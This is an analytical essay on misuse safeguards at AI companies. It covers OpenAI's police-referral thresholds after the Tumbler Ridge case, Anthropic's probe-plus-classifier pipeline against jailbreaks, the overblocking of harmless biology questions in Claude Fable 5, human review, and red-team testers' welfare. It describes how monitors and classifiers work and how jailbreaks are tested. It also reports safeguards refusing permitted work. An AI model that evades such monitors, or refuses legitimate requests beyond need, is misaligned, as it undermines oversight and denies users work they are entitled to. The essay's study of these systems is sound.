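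In February Eby had asked the federal government for rules on when AI companies must contact the police, The Logic reported. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a new bill or a digital safety bill the government had already proposed (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). A legal duty to report would stop OpenAI from quietly abandoning its new criteria. It could also encourage companies to report every doubtful case to protect themselves, especially if the law punished failures to report but not needless reports.

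### Figures that would help

The court may eventually release everything Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT. This would show how alarming her conversations were, but not how unusual they were compared with those in other accounts OpenAI reviewed.

OpenAI publishes detailed figures on related subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. This number shows that publishing a count is feasible. It doesn't show that OpenAI should report violence on the same scale, because the law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images, which are illegal in themselves, while a violent story usually is not.

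The page also reports 28 emergency requests from authorities for user data in those six months. There were ten in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. Neither set of figures includes cases in which OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative about a violent user.

Even an official count of referrals would not be enough. Thirty referrals a year could mean that OpenAI reports most of the dangerous users its reviewers find, or almost none of them. To judge the threshold, outsiders would need these figures for each country:

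- how many accounts software flagged for violence, how many of those a person reviewed, and how long the review took
- how many accounts OpenAI banned, how many it considered referring and how many it referred
- how often investigators recommended a referral and managers rejected it
- what the police did with each referral, including visits that injured someone or turned out to be needless
- how many banned users OpenAI caught returning, and how long they had been back
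- how many users it reviewed but did not refer later committed serious violence

The last figure is the hardest to obtain, because OpenAI usually won't know what happened to someone it did not report. Independent researchers could match a sample of past cases against court records under strict privacy rules. But serious attacks are so rare that a sample of a few hundred accounts would probably contain none, so the researchers would have to include lesser offences or combine data from several years and companies.

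A referral that prevents an attack can also look like a false positive, because the police visit someone who then does nothing violent. Researchers could compare users just above the referral threshold with users just below it, who should be similar apart from the referral. If the referred group later committed clearly less violence, that would be evidence that telling the police helps. But with 15 to 30 referrals a year, this comparison would take a very long time.

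The figures on returning users and rejected recommendations would be useful much sooner. OpenAI could compile both from its own records, and publishing totals would not reveal anyone's conversations. The number of recommendations managers rejected in 2025 would show whether the Tumbler Ridge decision was a rare exception (if they rejected two, for example) or how the company normally worked (if they rejected 200).

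## Classifiers and human reviewers around generative models

The OpenAI employees who disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge account saw it only because software had flagged it from an enormous number of private conversations. AI companies run several automatic checks before a person reads anything. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both use such checks to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The checks resemble a platform's moderation pipeline, except that software alone decides whether to block an answer and human reviewers get involved afterwards.

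### One question through the layers

Suppose a medical student asks Claude how a toxin in snake venom lowers blood pressure. The model is the first safeguard, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Some users try to get round this training with prompts known as jailbreaks, so companies add classifiers that can stop an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran on real traffic in December 2025. Its first classifier is a "linear probe". Claude computes thousands of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. This takes almost no extra computation because Claude has already computed the numbers. For one mid-sized model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations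 per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe has to score an answer before Claude has finished it, and a dangerous answer can begin like a harmless one. The researchers therefore trained the probe so that it could rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later became dangerous. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block an answer.

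If the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model trained as a classifier reads the question and the answer together, because some answers look innocent without the question. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

It blocks the answer if the result is high enough. The probe's score still counts, so the second classifier can clear a doubtful exchange but may not be able to outweigh a very high probe score.

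OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first, "a fast, topical classifier model", only determines whether a conversation is about biology, according to an OpenAI passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The student's question is about biology, so it would go on to a more expensive check. A topic is easier to recognize than bad intent, so this design should miss fewer dangerous questions at the first step, but it sends many more harmless ones to the second. Cunningham and colleagues give no refusal rates or costs for OpenAI's system.

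When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer the questions that its safeguards caught (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Under this arrangement, the student would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This is closer to ranking a post lower on a platform than to deleting it.

Human reviewers mostly deal with accounts and patterns of use, as OpenAI's did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Some misuse shows up only across many accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the example of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers, often through thousands of fake accounts. Each account might look ordinary by itself, so a company has to analyse its records later to find the pattern.

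### Refusals and computing costs

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. In the table, a "serious weakness" is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

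| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous system: separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

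The final design's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% listed for the previous system in the researchers' own table. The researchers contrast it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of 87%, but the previous system is a fairer comparison. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The big improvement is in cost. If the previous system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

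Some refusals stop genuine attempts at misuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be somewhat below 0.05%. It probably also varies between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biology student may be refused far more often than someone asking for recipes.

The security results are encouraging but rest on very few events. Testers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. If the design were no better than the previous system, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four designs also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the testers' rewards along the way.

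### A billion conversations a day

Serious misuse of a chatbot is probably much rarer than hate speech on a social network. In a hypothetical example, people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million involves serious misuse. The first classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. A second classifier checks the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. Human reviewers then act on 90% of the remaining real cases and 5% of the remaining false ones.

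| | Serious misuse | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept by the second classifier | 855 | about 10,000 |
| Acted on by reviewers | about 770 | about 500 |

After the first classifier, about one flag in 1,100 is correct. After the second, one in 13 is, which human reviewers can handle. If each of the 10,900 cases takes ten minutes to read, the company needs about 226 reviewers working eight-hour days. Without the second classifier, it would need more than 20,000.

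The second classifier can't recover the 100 real cases that the first one missed. A company might therefore loosen the first threshold and rely on the second classifier to remove the extra false flags. Anthropic's probe, which is loose in this way, passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. At a billion exchanges a day, that would mean 55 million for the second classifier and 500,000 refusals. Spending ten minutes on each refusal would take more than 10,000 people, so reviewers can read only a selection. How a company chooses that selection matters as much as the classifiers' accuracy, but Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss it.

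The example also assumes that the second classifier can easily detect the first one's mistakes. If it passed on 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, people would have to read about 101,000 cases. Nobody knows how rare serious misuse is. If the rate were one in ten million, only about one in 118 cases that reviewers read would be real.

Rarity also makes it almost impossible to measure what the software misses. In this example, a random sample would need 30 million conversations to contain about 30 cases of serious misuse. AI companies therefore measure recall mainly by paying people to attack the system. These tests measure how well the classifiers stop attacks that testers think of, which may differ from what real users try.

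### Questions with two possible uses

Platforms struggle with ambiguous rules, but they can sometimes fix them by adding an exception or rewriting a sentence. But in biology, a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a weapon can send the same request, and no rule about the text alone can separate them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Similarly, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

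At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to the weaker model. Anthropic knew that most of these questions were harmless but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Platforms set thresholds by the same reasoning, with less extreme numbers. If helping one weapon-maker is 9,999 times as bad as giving one student a weaker answer, the company should block any question with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous.

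*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the excessive blocking became a running joke among users and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules from which it creates training examples. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

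This means at least 85 of every 100 questions blocked earlier were ones Anthropic now allows, provided the new classifier doesn't miss dangerous questions more often than the old one did. The company still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less from the change than students and patients did.

The improvement in cybersecurity is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that programmers using Fable 5.1 in its Claude Code tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the safeguards. But the company also began letting people use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so the drop comes partly from a more permissive rule and doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking,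 so the safeguards would still block some harmless work.

Anthropic checks who its professional users are as well as what they ask. It offers vetted organizations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos. By November 2026, organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

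Meta's cross-check programme also treated listed users differently, partly because some were business partners. Vetting people for a professional need is easier to justify, and it gives an AI company information that no classifier can get from a conversation. It works less well for a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. A vetted organization can also employ someone dangerous or lose control of an account, so the company still has to monitor how people use the less restricted version.

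### Holding back a model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In November 2026, however, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

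Johnson's article treats the pause on releases and a separate six-week delay as the same thing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a postponement of the next model's initial training, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The pause on releases has no fixed length and ends when the classifiers are good enough.

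In his statement, Amodei does not explain what "good enough" means. The classifiers might have missed too much dangerous material, or caught it only by blocking too much harmless work. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met its standard unless it publishes the recall and refusal rates it requires.

An AI company makes the system that produces the harmful text, so it can retrain the model, score its internal activations, release a weaker version or release nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. A social network doesn't have equivalent options. People keep thinking of new insults while Meta trains a better classifier, and Meta would have to close the site to stop them from posting.

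That control gives AI companies less excuse than platforms for launching before their safeguards are ready. It also means the company that would lose money from a delay decides whether one is necessary. Anthropic did delay, at some cost to itself, but a competitor with the same test results could decide not to.

### How far the comparison with platforms holds

Reviewers at AI companies see conversations because software has flagged them, so they may defer to the flag as the reviewers of product advertisements did. In the example above, reviewers wrongly acted on 5% of harmless cases. If they acted on 50%, they would penalize about 5,000 harmless users a day instead of 500. A company could check for this deference by mixing in unflagged conversations and hiding the software's score from some reviewers. It would also need to include old conversations for which the correct decision is known,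 because a random selection would contain almost no real misuse.

Correlated errors are as much of a problem for generative models as on platforms, but here there is some evidence about how to reduce them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks. The scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of the probe and a separate classifier. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, probably because the probe uses Claude's internal numbers while the other classifier reads the text, so they fail on different exchanges. This suggests that a second reviewer on a platform would help more if they had new information, such as the user's explanation, than if they saw only what the first reviewer saw.

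The two checks are still far from independent. The researchers trained the probe mostly on the same examples as the other classifiers, using labels from a larger classifier. If the constitution wrongly treats a harmless subject as dangerous, every classifier trained on it and any reviewer who follows the same rules will probably make the same mistake.

AI companies get less outside help in finding such mistakes because chatbot conversations are private. Researchers can't collect them as they do public posts, and a user who has received dangerous instructions has no reason to complain. An AI company's proactive rate would therefore be close to 100% even if its software missed nearly everything. Wrongful blocks are easier to discover because the people affected complain, as Fable 5's users did. A company that relied on complaints would hear almost entirely about excessive blocking and might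 loosen its safeguards too far.

Under Anthropic's new system for businesses, customers store their data in their own cloud and by default do any human review themselves, so even Anthropic may not see the conversations. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. The customer often knows things that Anthropic could not, for example that an employee asking about break-ins is paid to test the company's security. But a small customer may have nobody qualified to review conversations, and a customer that is misusing the model will not report it. Anthropic may also lose reviewers' decisions that could have improved its classifiers.

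Users expect an answer within seconds, so a chatbot company could not have a person confirm each block in advance, however many reviewers it hired. A wrongful block usually does less damage than a wrongful removal, because the user can rephrase the question or use the weaker model's answer. It does more damage when the model is partway through hours of work. Someone with bad intentions can rephrase too, so a reviewer can learn more from repeated blocks on one account than from any single block.

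Human reviewers have to understand the cases they receive. On a platform, this may require a reviewer who speaks the right dialect. Telling ordinary virology from weapons work takes scientific training, and a reviewer without it has little to go on except the classifier's score. If a quarter of the 10,900 daily cases concerned biology and each took ten minutes, the company would need about 57 full-time biologists who can recognize weapons work, and few such people want to review chat logs all day. Consulting experts about the rules, as Anthropic did, costs much less and helps with the kinds of question the experts anticipated, but someone still has to judge the unusual ones.

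### The people who test models

Companies also pay people to try to make models produce harmful output, a practice known as red-teaming. In Anthropic's tests, people looked for ways to get answers about weapons. Other testers work on sexual abuse, self-harm or hate speech, which is closer to the material moderators see. But unlike moderators, who judge what someone else wrote, these testers often have to play an abuser or a bigot and keep going until the model responds.

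Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, call on social scientists and computer scientists to study testers' working arrangements and the psychological effects of the job, so that the industry does not repeat the mistakes it made with moderators. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue. They look for remedies in professions with similar demands, such as acting, therapy and war photography. An actor, for instance, may have routines for leaving a disturbing role behind after a performance. Neither paper measures how many testers become ill.

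Gauthier and colleagues also expect red-teaming to carry risks like those they found among moderators, but they didn't study any testers. Their measure of exposure would not fit the job well, because it counts hours spent viewing distressing content and doesn't account for having to write it.

Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, who take short tasks through an online marketplace and usually have no employer to provide counselling. A warning before the task may be their only protection. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied how such warnings should work. They held separate sessions of about an hour with 15 people who design tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of the marketplaces. Participants described a task they knew, imagined an ideal warning and then criticized the researchers' mock-ups, which ranged from a general notice to filters that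 let workers avoid subjects such as harassment.

The workers wanted specific warnings and a real chance to decline. Some task designers feared that detailed warnings would deter too many workers. The marketplaces wanted to protect workers without interfering much or reducing the supply of labour. Vague warnings therefore suit the designers and marketplaces, but not the workers who do the tasks.

A warning that lists exactly what a test contains could also affect the results by changing who signs up and how they behave. But a designer can name the subject and say how graphic the material is without revealing the test itself. Paying workers for the time they spent if they stop partway through would also help, since someone who loses the fee by leaving is not really free to leave.

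Qian and colleagues asked people what they preferred and did not test whether warnings prevent harm. They cite evidence from social media that warnings can make some people more anxious beforehand, especially those with past trauma. An experiment could randomly give testers a general warning, a specific one, or a specific one with the right to switch tasks without penalty, and follow their symptoms for several months. Until someone runs such an experiment, a warning is better regarded as a way to obtain consent than as a way to prevent harm.

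None of this research observed the staff who review flagged conversations inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies' technical papers report hours of testing and refusal rates, but they don't describe reviewers' daily work, including how many cases each person reads, whether a quota applies, whether reviewers see the classifier's score, how often they disagree with it, and whether a reviewer who keeps seeing the same mistake can get the constitution changed. Researchers answered such questions about platforms only by interviewing moderators and watching them work.

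Access may be easier to arrange than it was for Roberts in 2012. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. The company could let researchers sit with its reviewers on similar terms, with users' names removed from the conversations. Even a few weeks of observation would show whether reviewers have time to read a whole conversation and feel able to overrule the software.
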